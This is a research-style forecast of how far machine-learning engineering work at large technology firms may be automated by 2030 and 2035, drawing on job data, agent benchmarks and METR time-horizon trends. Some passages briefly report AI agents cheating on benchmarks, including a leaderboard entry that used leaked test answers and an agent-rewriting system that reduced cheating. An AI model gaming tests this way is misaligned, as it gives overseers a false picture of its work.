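# Forecasting the automation of machine-learning engineering jobs at large technology firms, 2030 to 2035

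## What machine-learning engineers do and what "largely automated" means

Machine-learning engineers build, deploy and maintain software systems that learn from data. Large technology firms use them to rank advertisements, recommend videos, filter spam and catch fraud. Some of these firms have begun to hand parts of the engineers' work to AI agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and react to the results over many steps. How automated the job will be by 2030 or 2035 depends a good deal on how automation is measured. AI could complete most of the tasks while a firm employs as many engineers as before, and a job can keep its title even if the work changes almost entirely.

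The forecast concerns routine work, meaning tasks whose goal is already set and whose result a test or score can check, such as writing a data pipeline or tuning a training run. Judgment tasks, such as choosing which problem to work on or deciding whether a system is safe to launch, have no quick automatic check.

### One ad-ranking model, stage by stage

Meta ranks the ads it could show on Facebook and Instagram partly by using models that estimate how likely a person is to click on an ad or buy something after seeing it. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Meta, describes ranking systems of this kind as portfolios of dozens of models, each with its own training data, inputs, architecture and hardware limits. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, divides the work on a model into seven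 stages.

An engineer first builds the data pipeline, the code that collects records of which ads people saw and clicked, removes malformed records and separates training data from test data. This work is routine once someone has decided what the records should contain. Feature engineering then turns the cleaned records into the model's inputs, such as the number of shoe ads a person has clicked this month. The code must compute the same value in live service as it did in training. If the values differ, predictions get worse without any error message. Coding and testing a feature is routine. Thinking of a useful one is only partly routine, and deciding whether the firm should use that piece of personal data at all is a judgment task.

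In the training stage the engineer changes the model's design or settings, trains it on a shared pool of processors and compares the result with the current version. Gao and colleagues break one such round, as engineers do it by hand, into six phases:

1. finding an idea in the literature, internal proposals or the model's own history;
2. deciding which ideas deserve computing time;
3. writing the code change without breaking other software that depends on the model;
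4. launching the run and rescuing it when it fails;
5. working out whether an apparent gain is real, and for which ads and users;
6. writing a proposal with a launch recommendation.

One round of work on a single model takes several weeks. Phases three and four are routine, and so is most of the statistics in phase five. The first two are harder to check because their results are known only after an expensive run. Even so, the agent that Gao and colleagues built takes on all six phases, including coming up with ideas, while an engineer approves its hypotheses, its plan and computing budget, its results and its written proposal. Which work counts as routine can therefore change. Once a firm can reliably score ideas after testing them, generating ideas starts to look like a search that software can run.

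Serving means putting the trained model behind a program that answers live requests, including malformed ones, quickly enough, and making the model run cheaply. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a particular chip, for a fleet that mixes Nvidia and AMD graphics processors, ordinary processors and Meta's own chips. Few people can write good kernels, but the task is routine in the sense used here because anyone can measure whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs.

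Monitoring covers the measurements and alarms that engineers use to detect when a live model has gone wrong, and release checks cover the tests, records and policy rules that a new version must satisfy. Engineers can write both to a specification. Tran and colleagues plant mistakes in their tasks that illustrate what can go wrong, such as a monitor that reports numbers but has no threshold for raising an alarm, or a release check that can never fail. Setting the threshold and deciding whether to launch when the evidence is mixed take judgment. The last stage, end-to-end integration, covers changes that affect several of the other stages. A new data format can break a feature, the repaired feature can require retraining, and the retrained model can make the old release thresholds meaningless. Each piece has a check, but someone has to know which pieces a change will affect.

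### The role, its neighbours and its levels

A software engineer may do several of these things without handling a model. The official US definition of software developers, which the forecasting site Metaculus reproduces, covers analysing users' needs and designing, building and updating programs, but does not mention learning from data. Data scientists apply machine learning to extract and analyse information from large datasets, according to the definition in O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*, part of the US Labor Department's occupation database. They differ from machine-learning engineers mostly in what they deliver, which is typically an analysis or a prototype rather than a system that has to keep working. They need only scripting skills, according to Built In's *Machine Learning Engineer vs. Data Scientist*, a trade-press comparison. Research scientists look for new methods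 and may succeed with a finding that never reaches a product.

Employers do not apply these distinctions consistently. Posey (2020), in *Will Machine Learning Engineers Exist in 10 Years?*, compared advertisements for the role at leading technology firms. One was for candidates with a doctorate in mathematics, statistics or operations research, another for candidates with a computer-science degree and a year or more of software development, ideally with some exposure to computer vision or language processing, and a third for candidates with three years of experience building production machine-learning systems.

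Large firms grade their engineers on a numbered ladder. On Google's, the usual reference point, an L3 engineer is a new graduate who completes tasks that others have defined. An L4 engineer works on larger pieces with less help, and an L5, or senior, engineer owns a system and decides how to improve it. Staff engineers, at L6 and L7, set technical direction across teams. Other firms' numbers do not always match Google's. Teal's *Machine Learning Engineer Job Titles*, a commercial careers guide and a thin source, lists junior engineers' work as data preparation, feature engineering and help with implementation under supervision, which would put the most routine work at the bottom of the ladder. But the weeks of experiment-running that Gao and colleagues set out to automate had been taking up senior engineers' time.

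### Why no official count exists

Official US statistics classify workers using the Standard Occupational Classification, whose current version dates from 2018. The corresponding survey codes, listed in IPUMS USA's *2018-onward Occupation Codes*, include software developers and a residual category, "computer occupations, all other", but not machine-learning engineers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Revitalizing Federal Jobs Data* criticizes the same gap for AI roles in general. O*NET OnLine places "machine learning scientist" under computer and information research scientists, but this doesn't settle where machine-learning engineers belong. Depending on how an employer describes the duties, the same engineer could be classified under software developers, data scientists or the residual category.

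The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* says the final structure of the revised Standard Occupational Classification is due in 2027 and agencies will start using it in 2028. Even if the revision adds the occupation, the official series would begin too late to show how many engineers there were before AI agents spread. The Australian Bureau of Statistics has gone further, proposing a new occupation of "Artificial Intelligence Engineer" for 2027 in its *Consultation draft*. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and the bureau's *OSCA* (2024) page describes the feedback as still under review.

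Private data fill part of the gap. Lightcast, a firm that collects job advertisements and worker profiles, lists machine-learning engineers as a branch of artificial intelligence engineers in its *List of changes in LOT v7*. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) used Lightcast's data to estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States built AI systems in March 2026. Machine-learning engineers are one part of this group. Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to identify advertisements for building AI from the duties listed, calculated the share of such advertisements in each occupation, and multiplied that share by the number of people in the occupation. An older, broader definition from the same research centre gives a total of nearly 28 million.

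Anyone can repeat the method in 2030, but it can show job losses that haven't happened. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people and half its job advertisements are for building AI, so the estimate is 50,000. If firms then freeze hiring for those posts and their share of new advertisements drops to a quarter, the estimate falls to 25,000 even though nobody has left.

### AutoML and the predictions of 2020

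Automated machine learning (AutoML) software selects and tunes models. The user supplies data, a range of possible settings and a score to maximise, and the program tries combinations and keeps the best. Some versions also search over the layout of a neural network. Gao and colleagues note that these tools need a well-defined search space and a single objective. An ads engineer, by contrast, can change any line of a large codebase, and the change has to raise accuracy by a statistically convincing margin, fit the hardware and pass a launch review.

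In 2020 the consulting firm McKinsey told companies to plan their hiring around AutoML. Its *Rethinking AI talent strategy as automated machine learning comes of age* forecast that over five years demand for "AutoML practitioners", business experts with some training in the tools, would be twice the demand for data scientists. Firms would still need purely technical data scientists, but "far fewer than most currently predict". A North American retailer had already retrained several hundred business-intelligence staff to do customer segmentation that trained data scientists used to do, and a manufacturer had put about 200 process engineers and line managers through a five-day course.

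The same article gives reason to doubt that tuning software alone would shrink the profession. It reported that data scientists spent 60 to 80 percent of their time preparing data and, by some analyses, about 4 percent testing and tuning code. If a tool removes a task that takes up a share *s* of working time, and the worker spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks in the same proportions as before, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is 1.04 for testing and tuning. It would be between 2.5 and 5 for data preparation, but McKinsey described automating that work more as an aim of the field than an achievement.

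McKinsey also listed conditions under which a company should keep its specialists. One was that a 1 or 2 percent gain in accuracy would matter to the model's value, as it does at an advertising firm. Gao and colleagues' headline results for one experimental model are error reductions of 0.44 to 2.56 percent. So business staff took over the simpler modelling at retailers and manufacturers, while at large technology firms tuning became a smaller part of the engineers' job, which increasingly consisted of working on data and infrastructure and running experiments. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, which fits this reading, scripts that launched and evaluated runs with an engineer still in charge raised throughput less than the agent did. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent's ability to move between phases without waiting for a person.

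Posey's prediction was bolder and relied on a different mechanism. Posey expected the role to dissolve into ordinary software engineering. Universities would teach machine learning to nearly everyone, ready-made models would be available through simple programming interfaces, and only niche projects would need a specialist. The prediction did not involve AI doing the engineer's work. The article first appeared on Medium on 28 April 2020, according to Machine Learning Times' *Machine Learning Engineers Will Not Exist In 10 Years* (2020). A week later, Nicolas Omont of the software vendor Dataiku replied in *Machine Learning Engineers Won't Be Replaced Anytime Soon*. Omont agreed that titles and duties varied widely but found it hard to imagine the two roles merging.

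Posey's prediction that the title "machine-learning engineer" would vanish within ten years runs until April 2030, and the title is still in use. In Rathinam and Kinoshita's count of job advertisements for building AI since 2010, machine-learning engineer and software developer are both among the four most common occupations. Posey roughly expected software developers to do this work, but employers have also kept advertising for specialists. If the prediction had come true in full, the number of people called machine-learning engineers would have fallen to zero even if AI had taken over none of their tasks.

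### Three outcomes and how to check them

"Largely automated" might mean that AI does most of the routine tasks, that the job has become supervising AI, or that firms employ far fewer people. The thresholds below are set at one half in each case. This is a convention, and a forecaster could reasonably choose a stricter threshold, but any threshold has to be set before the results come in.

| Outcome | Threshold, at the end of 2030 and of 2035 | Evidence |
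|---|---|---|
| Most routine tasks done by AI | AI completes more than half of routine work at large firms, weighted by the hours a skilled engineer would need, with no person redoing it | Random samples of code changes, training runs and launch proposals |
| Job redefined around supervising AI | The median machine-learning engineer spends more than half of engineering time directing, reviewing and approving AI work | Time-use surveys; duties listed in job advertisements |
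| Headcount at least halved | A fixed group of large firms employs at most half as many people in the role as in March 2026 | Payroll records or worker profiles, sorted by duties |

Weighting by hours matters because a count of tasks can overstate automation. If an agent makes a hundred five-minute fixes while an engineer spends a 40-hour week on one fault, AI has done 99 percent of the tasks but 17 percent of the work. The mix of tasks should also stay as it was in 2026, much as a price index follows a fixed basket of goods. Otherwise, experiments that nobody would have paid an engineer to run could push the figure past one half by themselves. Two of the measures that Gao and colleagues use would work almost unchanged: the fraction of training runs that finish without human help, and the fraction of proposals that pass review without rework. They publish both only as improvements on an earlier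 baseline, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether Meta has passed one half.

Job titles are of little use for judging the second outcome. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* describes "retooled jobs", which keep their titles while their tasks change, such as the job of an electrician at a home-battery company whose work no longer fully matches the official description. Some small teams at Meta may already have reached the second outcome. In Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), engineers agree on the experiment plan with the agent, approve its computing budget and make the final decision on launches. The agent runs the experiments in between, sometimes for weeks.

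The headcount threshold counts a fall from any cause, so a recession or offshoring could trigger it. Advertisements for jobs building AI dipped in 2023, which Rathinam and Kinoshita tentatively link to a wider slump in technical hiring. Official forecasts will offer little to compare with at the halfway point, because BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) run from 2025 to 2035 with no figures for the years between.

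Meta's figures illustrate how loosely the first outcome is tied to the third. Meta reports that three engineers using the agent can now improve eight ranking models, which used to take sixteen engineers, two per model. The figure comes from early adopters and counts proposals rather than the gains from them. Taken at face value, it means Meta could do the same work with fewer than a fifth of the engineers, or keep all sixteen and have them improve about 43 models, including some from the long tail that Gao and colleagues say rarely gets an expert's attention.

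## How AI agents perform on machine-learning engineering tasks

Researchers test an AI agent by giving it a written task, some files and a computer, letting it work without help for a fixed time, and scoring the result. A language model cannot run programs by itself, so every agent has a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. Scores depend on the model, the harness, the time limit and the hardware, and published results often differ in all four.

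AI agents do much better in competitions than on production tests. In competitions, which provide the longest series of results, an agent has to build the most accurate model it can from a prepared dataset. In production tests, it has to change an existing system without breaking the rest of it, which is closer to the daily work at a large firm.

### Competition tasks

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The researchers, at OpenAI, started from 5,673 finished contests, dropped those run by the community and screened the remaining 586 by hand. In each contest, the agent gets the original description and data and must submit predictions for examples whose answers it cannot see. Because Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, the researchers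 made new test sets for many of the contests, usually by holding back a tenth of the training data.

Agents normally get 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. They can write code, train models and check any number of times that their submission file has a valid format. The checker gives no score, so to measure accuracy an agent has to set aside some of its data for testing. The rules forbid looking up published solutions or filling in predictions from the language model's knowledge. Chan and colleagues scan the agents' logs for violations and compare the agents' code with 50 leading public solutions to each contest.

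An agent's score depends on where its submission would rank on the contest's human leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10 percent of a contest with 1,000 or more teams, but only the top 40 percent if there were fewer than 250. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. This is a demanding standard, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. The comparison with people is uneven in both directions, because human entrants often had weeks or months, while agents can use methods and pretrained models that did not exist when some of the contests ran.

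In October 2024 the best combination of model and harness was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE. It won medals in 16.9 percent of attempts, or 34.1 percent when it had eight tries at each contest and only the best counted. About one attempt in six produced no valid submission. Agents exhausted the machine's memory or disk, and rarely accounted for how long their code would take to run.

Scores have since risen more than fourfold. The figures below up to February 2026 come from the leaderboard OpenAI keeps in the benchmark's code repository, *mle bench*. Later figures come from Huawei's *ScienceFlow* (2026) and from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at Google and Johns Hopkins University. The three tiers are based on Chan and colleagues' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training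 time.

| Date | Agent and model | Under 2 hours (22 contests) | 2 to 10 hours (38) | Over 10 hours (15) | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 57.9% | 40.0% | 59.6% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
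| August 2026 | ScienceFlow, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.3% | 74.6% | 44.4% | 70.2% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | – | – | – | 70.7% |

Pro² Agent won medals in 57 of the 75 contests (76.0 percent) when given 48 hours instead of 24, and beat the median human entrant in 84 percent. Chen and colleagues ran it once at each time limit. The agent keeps a list of what might be limiting its model's performance, tests one change at a time and revises the list after each result. One older entry on OpenAI's leaderboard scored higher, at 77.8 percent, but its developers acknowledged using leaked test answers. *mle bench* lists several contests with such leaks. In one, the task is to predict whether people who request a free pizza online will get one, and a data field reveals the outcome.

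Nearly all of the improvement between February and August 2026 came from the middle tier. On the easiest contests, several agents built on different models have scored exactly 80.3 percent, and the scoring may be part of the reason. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a contest to spot cactuses in aerial photographs in which 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, and an agent that scored 0.99996 won no medal. In the hardest tier, the leading agents have stayed between 40 and 47 percent since December 2025, or six to seven of the 15 contests. The tiers resemble a crude version of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. The tiers' hours do not convert directly into a time horizon, however, because a sensible solution takes a person less time than a medal-winning one.

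### The model, its training and its harness

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of recent models on these contests. It tests ten models on the 22 easiest contests, with 12 hours for each, in a custom harness. For nine of the models, it also reports a score in Codex or Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's general-purpose coding agents.

| Model | Medals in Du and colleagues' harness | Medals in a general coding agent |
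|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview | 63.6% | – |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) |
| Ornith-1.5-35B | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) |

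The top five models are effectively tied. One contest is worth 4.5 points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is a single medal, and the larger models have only one run each. In the general coding agents, GLM-5.3 leads instead.

MLExpert's own score is more informative. The model is a retrained version of Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest model in the table and far smaller than the models MLExpert caught up with. Du and colleagues built software that converts old Kaggle contests into practice tasks, kept 154 of them, added 134 from an existing collection and removed any that overlapped with MLE-bench. Training on general coding examples raised the medal rate from 37.9 to 47.0 percent, and imitating a larger model's work on machine-learning tasks raised it to 62.1. The last ten points came from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and a program rewards good results. Each time an experiment finished,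 the program rewarded or penalised all the decisions made since the previous experiment, from −1 for a crash to slightly over 2 for a gold medal. This training method requires an automatic score and a supply of tasks, and a large firm with years of logged training runs probably has both for its routine modelling work.

Researchers dispute how much the harness, the software around the model, matters. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) changed only the harness and held the model, hardware and time fixed. Letting the model open files and run commands produced by far the largest gain. With that ability, a single long session using a few simple tools matched or beat four elaborate research systems on 30 MLE-bench contests, with every frontier model tested. Making the harness more complex could also lower performance. In a smaller trial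 on 14 contests, three agents that sent one another messages won medals 33.3 percent of the time, against 55.7 percent for one agent working alone.

Chen and colleagues' harness helped greatly on the 22 easiest contests, where its first complete solution earned a medal 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for a plain coding loop using the same Gemini models. This may be compatible with Brilliantov and colleagues' tests, in which only a small model did better on average with an elaborate harness, and only slightly. Chen and colleagues used a lightweight model to write the code. They also compared first attempts, and a plain agent can narrow the gap over 24 hours. If strong models need only a simple harness, a firm gets most of the gain from each new model by switching to it.

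### Agents that improve other agents' code

Harnesses are code that engineers write and tune, and agents have begun to do this too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a rewrite of another agent's code. The system runs the rewritten agent on a set of tasks with a fixed dollar budget, scores its solutions on hidden data and keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best version so far.

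In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Its score on the selection tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent that the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, one of which used 22 MLE-bench contests. On a separate set of tasks, the rewrites reduced how often the agent cheated.

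The eight days of computing did not replace two years of engineering, though, because they still depended on human work. The process started from a simplified version of AIDE, which people had designed, and Weco's production agent wrote the rewrites. People also chose the tasks and the scoring. One repeat run kept only two rewrites, and another kept only four. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the improved agents propose the rewrites, the results were too noisy to tell whether it did better than the production agent. Every agent under revision ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a light model, and Brilliantov and colleagues' results suggest that better harnesses would add less to a stronger model.

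### Changes to production code

For MLOps-Bench, a test that divides the work on a model into seven stages, Tran and colleagues at Oracle chose 31 public repositories of machine-learning software by hand and froze a copy of each. A pipeline built on a language model then searched the code for something missing, such as checks on a prediction service's inputs, and wrote a request for it. Each request includes the reason the change matters, a description of the relevant code, the new behaviour required and what must stay the same.

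For each request, the pipeline also wrote a reference solution and a plausible but faulty one. The faulty version might compute a feature differently in training and in live service, or save a model without recording where it came from. The pipeline then wrote the tests. About three per task check the new behaviour, and these must fail on the faulty version and pass on the reference. About four more check that existing functions still work. This produced 212 tasks. Tran and colleagues used 25, from two repositories, to develop the method and kept the other 187, from the remaining 29 repositories, for evaluation.

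Engineers who audited samples of this material found that all 25 tasks they checked were genuine production work. They also judged that nine out of ten sets of tests fully covered what the request asked for.

The agent sees the request and the code but not the tests or the reference solution. After it finishes, Tran and colleagues add the hidden tests and run them. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

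| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 52.9% |
| Basic agent | GPT-5.5 | 16.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 52.3% |
| Basic agent | Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 39.2% |
| Basic agent | GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 31.4% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of tasks GPT-5.5 solved in Codex is 25.0 to 43.1 percent. The model solved nearly twice as many tasks in Codex as in the basic agent, which Tran and colleagues say could not browse the code, run tests or repair its mistakes. This fits Brilliantov and colleagues' finding about access to commands.

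The coding agents did best on monitoring and, more surprisingly, on end-to-end tasks, which affect several stages at once. Several agents struggled with feature engineering and serving. The most likely reason for the strong end-to-end results is that the requests are so detailed. One request, for a system that forecasts hospital waiting times, requires the agent to build a release process with limits that include at least 10,000 rows of data, a loss of model quality of no more than 2 percent and a response time of 500 milliseconds or less for 95 percent of requests. The agent therefore did not have to use its own judgment to choose those limits. A new feature, by contrast, has to be consistent with existing code in more than one place. But there are only about 27 evaluation tasks per stage, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

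### Solved tasks and passed tests

Codex passed 68.7 percent of the tests but solved 31.2 percent of the tasks. The 187 tasks carry 1,299 tests, an average of 6.95 each. If every test had the same 0.687 chance of passing, whatever happened to the others, the share of tasks with no failures would be about

0.687^6.95 ≈ 0.074,

or 7 percent. Codex solved more than four times as many. Its failures must therefore cluster, with some tasks passing every test and others failing several at once. A total of about 407 failed tests falls on about 129 unsolved tasks, or roughly three failures each.

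Clustering of failures helps a firm that wants to automate whole tasks. Almost a third of the changes in this experiment needed no repair, whereas nearly every change would have needed some if the failures had been spread evenly. But the firm has to know which changes need no repair, and in this experiment only the hidden tests could identify them. Someone in the firm would have to write equivalent tests or review every change.

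Tran and colleagues take the gap between the share of tests passed and the share of tasks solved as a sign that agents often make substantial partial progress, but their numbers only weakly support this. Of the 1,299 tests, 736 check behaviour that already worked, so an agent that changed nothing could pass 57 percent of the tests without solving any tasks. Five of the six agents passed fewer than that, so they must have broken things that worked before. The sixth, Codex, did better, but only because of the tasks it solved. If tests are spread evenly across tasks, it passed about 54 percent of the tests on the tasks it failed, no more than if it had left that code unchanged.

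The types of error help explain the clustering. Among Codex's failed tasks, 56.8 percent involved code that ran but did the wrong thing. Another 34.1 percent came from failed imports or missing packages, which meant the program could not load software it needed. One such mistake can stop a whole file of tests from running. These errors accounted for 54.7 percent of Claude Code's failures with Sonnet 4.6 and 34 percent with Opus 4.6, though another 14 percent of the Opus failures were tests that ran out of time. Import and package errors are usually quick to find and fix once someone runs the code in the right environment. If Codex had avoided all of them and made no other mistake on those tasks, it would have solved about 55 percent of the tasks overall. That is an upper bound, since some of those patches probably had deeper faults.

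These results are already somewhat dated, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 both had successors by the time the results appeared in October 2026. The test is also easier than real work in some ways. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that generated requests can be more localised and explicit than those engineers receive, and that public repositories do not fully represent commercial systems. The models may also have been trained on the public code, but could not have been trained on a firm's private code. The test is harsher than practice in one respect, because the agent gets no review comments or second attempt. Tran and colleagues give no human score, so nobody knows how many tasks an experienced engineer would get entirely right the first time.

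### Why competition scores run ahead

The same model, GPT-5.5 in Codex, won medals in 68.2 percent of the easiest MLE-bench contests and solved 31.2 percent of MLOps-Bench tasks, so the age of the models does not explain the difference. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the medal threshold and the requirement to pass every test are both conventions. Even so, four differences between the tasks favour a higher score on MLE-bench.

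An agent in a contest can measure its progress as it works. In a contest to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images, ScienceFlow's agent spent a day trying different models and combining them, checking its error measure after each experiment, and cut it from 0.110 to 0.060. An MLOps-Bench agent can write its own tests, but it gets no number showing which requirement it has overlooked. A program can score the result of both kinds of task, but only the contest gives the agent a good substitute for that score while it works.

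Contests are also graded less strictly. Only the predictions count, so untidy code doesn't lower the score, and an entry needs to be better than most rivals rather than correct in every respect. On MLOps-Bench, an agent fails the whole task if it fails a single test.

Chan and colleagues point out that their contests have clear problem statements, clean data and a fixed measure of success, while in real research and development "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". Organisers do much of the work before a contest begins, including collecting and cleaning the data, which is part of the engineer's job at a firm.

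Finally, models get more practice at contests. Many old contests are public, often with the winners' explanations, and MLExpert shows how much a model can gain from training on them. Models might also have memorised the answers. To test this, Chan and colleagues rewrote the contest descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.4 percent. They give no such evidence for later models.

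PostTrainBench, which Chen and colleagues also used, removes one of these advantages. The agent receives a language model that has had only its initial training and must make it good at a particular skill, such as mathematics or answering medical questions. The agent still has a score to maximise, but it must find its own training data and choose a method. With ten hours on one processor, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 27.2, against 51.1 for the versions released by the models' own developers, who had far more time. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2 and beat the developers' versions at calling external software functions, by 94.4 to 85.0. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 41.8.

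Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol closed more than a third of the gap on PostTrainBench but added only one medal on the easiest MLE-bench contests. Newer models have more room to improve on PostTrainBench because it is harder, and they have at least as much room on MLOps-Bench. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 31.2 percent of the MLOps-Bench tasks, and the agents that firms could use by the end of 2026 would probably solve more.

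## Extrapolating the length of task that AI can complete

Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate to 2030 because they cannot exceed 100 percent and many stop rising well before that. The medal rate on the easiest MLE-bench contests has already levelled off at about 80 percent. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, in hours of skilled human work. This measure has no upper limit, and METR has estimates for models going back to 2019. Extending the trend to 2030 or 2035 is simple, but the forecast can be no more reliable than those estimates.

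### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, each scored by a program. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the first version, which had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One 56-minute task is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that converts data from one format to another, which resembles a small piece of data-pipeline work.

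Skilled people are then timed doing the tasks, with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. One very slow attempt distorts this less than it would an ordinary average. If METR has no usable time for a task, its researchers estimate one.

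Next, METR runs each model on each task, typically six to eight times, checks the runs for cheating and marks each one as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results. Alexander Barry, who explains the statistics for METR (2026), gives an equation for the probability *p* that a model completes a task of length *t*. It simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

METR picks *h* and *β* separately for each model so that the curve matches that model's passes and failures as closely as possible. The time horizon is *h*, the task length *t* at which the probability of success is one half, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of about 0.6. On this shallow curve, the model completes about 82 percent of one-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks.

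The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50 percent success rate also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task. On tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

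### From one hour to 27 hours

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (Kwa et al., March 2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, could complete tasks that take human experts about 50 minutes with a 50% success rate. The length of task that leading models could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, the paper projected that AI would reach tasks of one work-month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

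Growth has been faster than one doubling every seven months, which would have taken the horizon from 50 minutes in March 2025 to about six hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or between three and four working days, for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. Machine-learning engineers do optimization work of this kind when they tune a training run or speed up a kernel. The models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

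The doubling time depends on which models and tasks go into the calculation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision published in January, compares the original tasks with an enlarged set:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the oldest models on the enlarged set, so both figures in the first row use the same early results. November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024, but the tasks changed again in between, so the two figures don't show a slowdown. A cruder check uses only the end points. The length of task that AI can complete rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months,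 or one every 4.2 months.

### Projecting the horizon forward

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its length after *t* months is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time in months. To find when the horizon reaches some target length *H*, rearrange this to

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀).

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, 74 times as long as 27 hours, so the horizon must double 6.2 times to reach it. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a work-year after 22 months, around October 2028. At seven months per doubling, it takes 43 months, until mid-2030, and at 12 months per doubling, it takes until early 2033.

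These dates are for 50 percent success, and many firms would want a higher rate from a system they leave to work alone. In the equation for METR's curve, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50 percent horizons. GPT-5 had a similar ratio, with an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to figures from METR's report on the model cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Opus 4.6 the ratio was about ten. Reaching the same task length at 80 percent success takes 2.3 more doublings if the ratio is five, and 3.3 more if it is ten.

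| Target | *d* = 3.6 months | *d* = 7 months | *d* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours), 50% success | September 2027 | June 2028 | July 2029 |
| Work-month, 80% success, ratio of 5 | May 2028 | October 2029 | November 2031 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours), 50% success | October 2028 | July 2030 | February 2033 |
| Work-year, 80% success, ratio of 5 | June 2029 | November 2031 | June 2035 |
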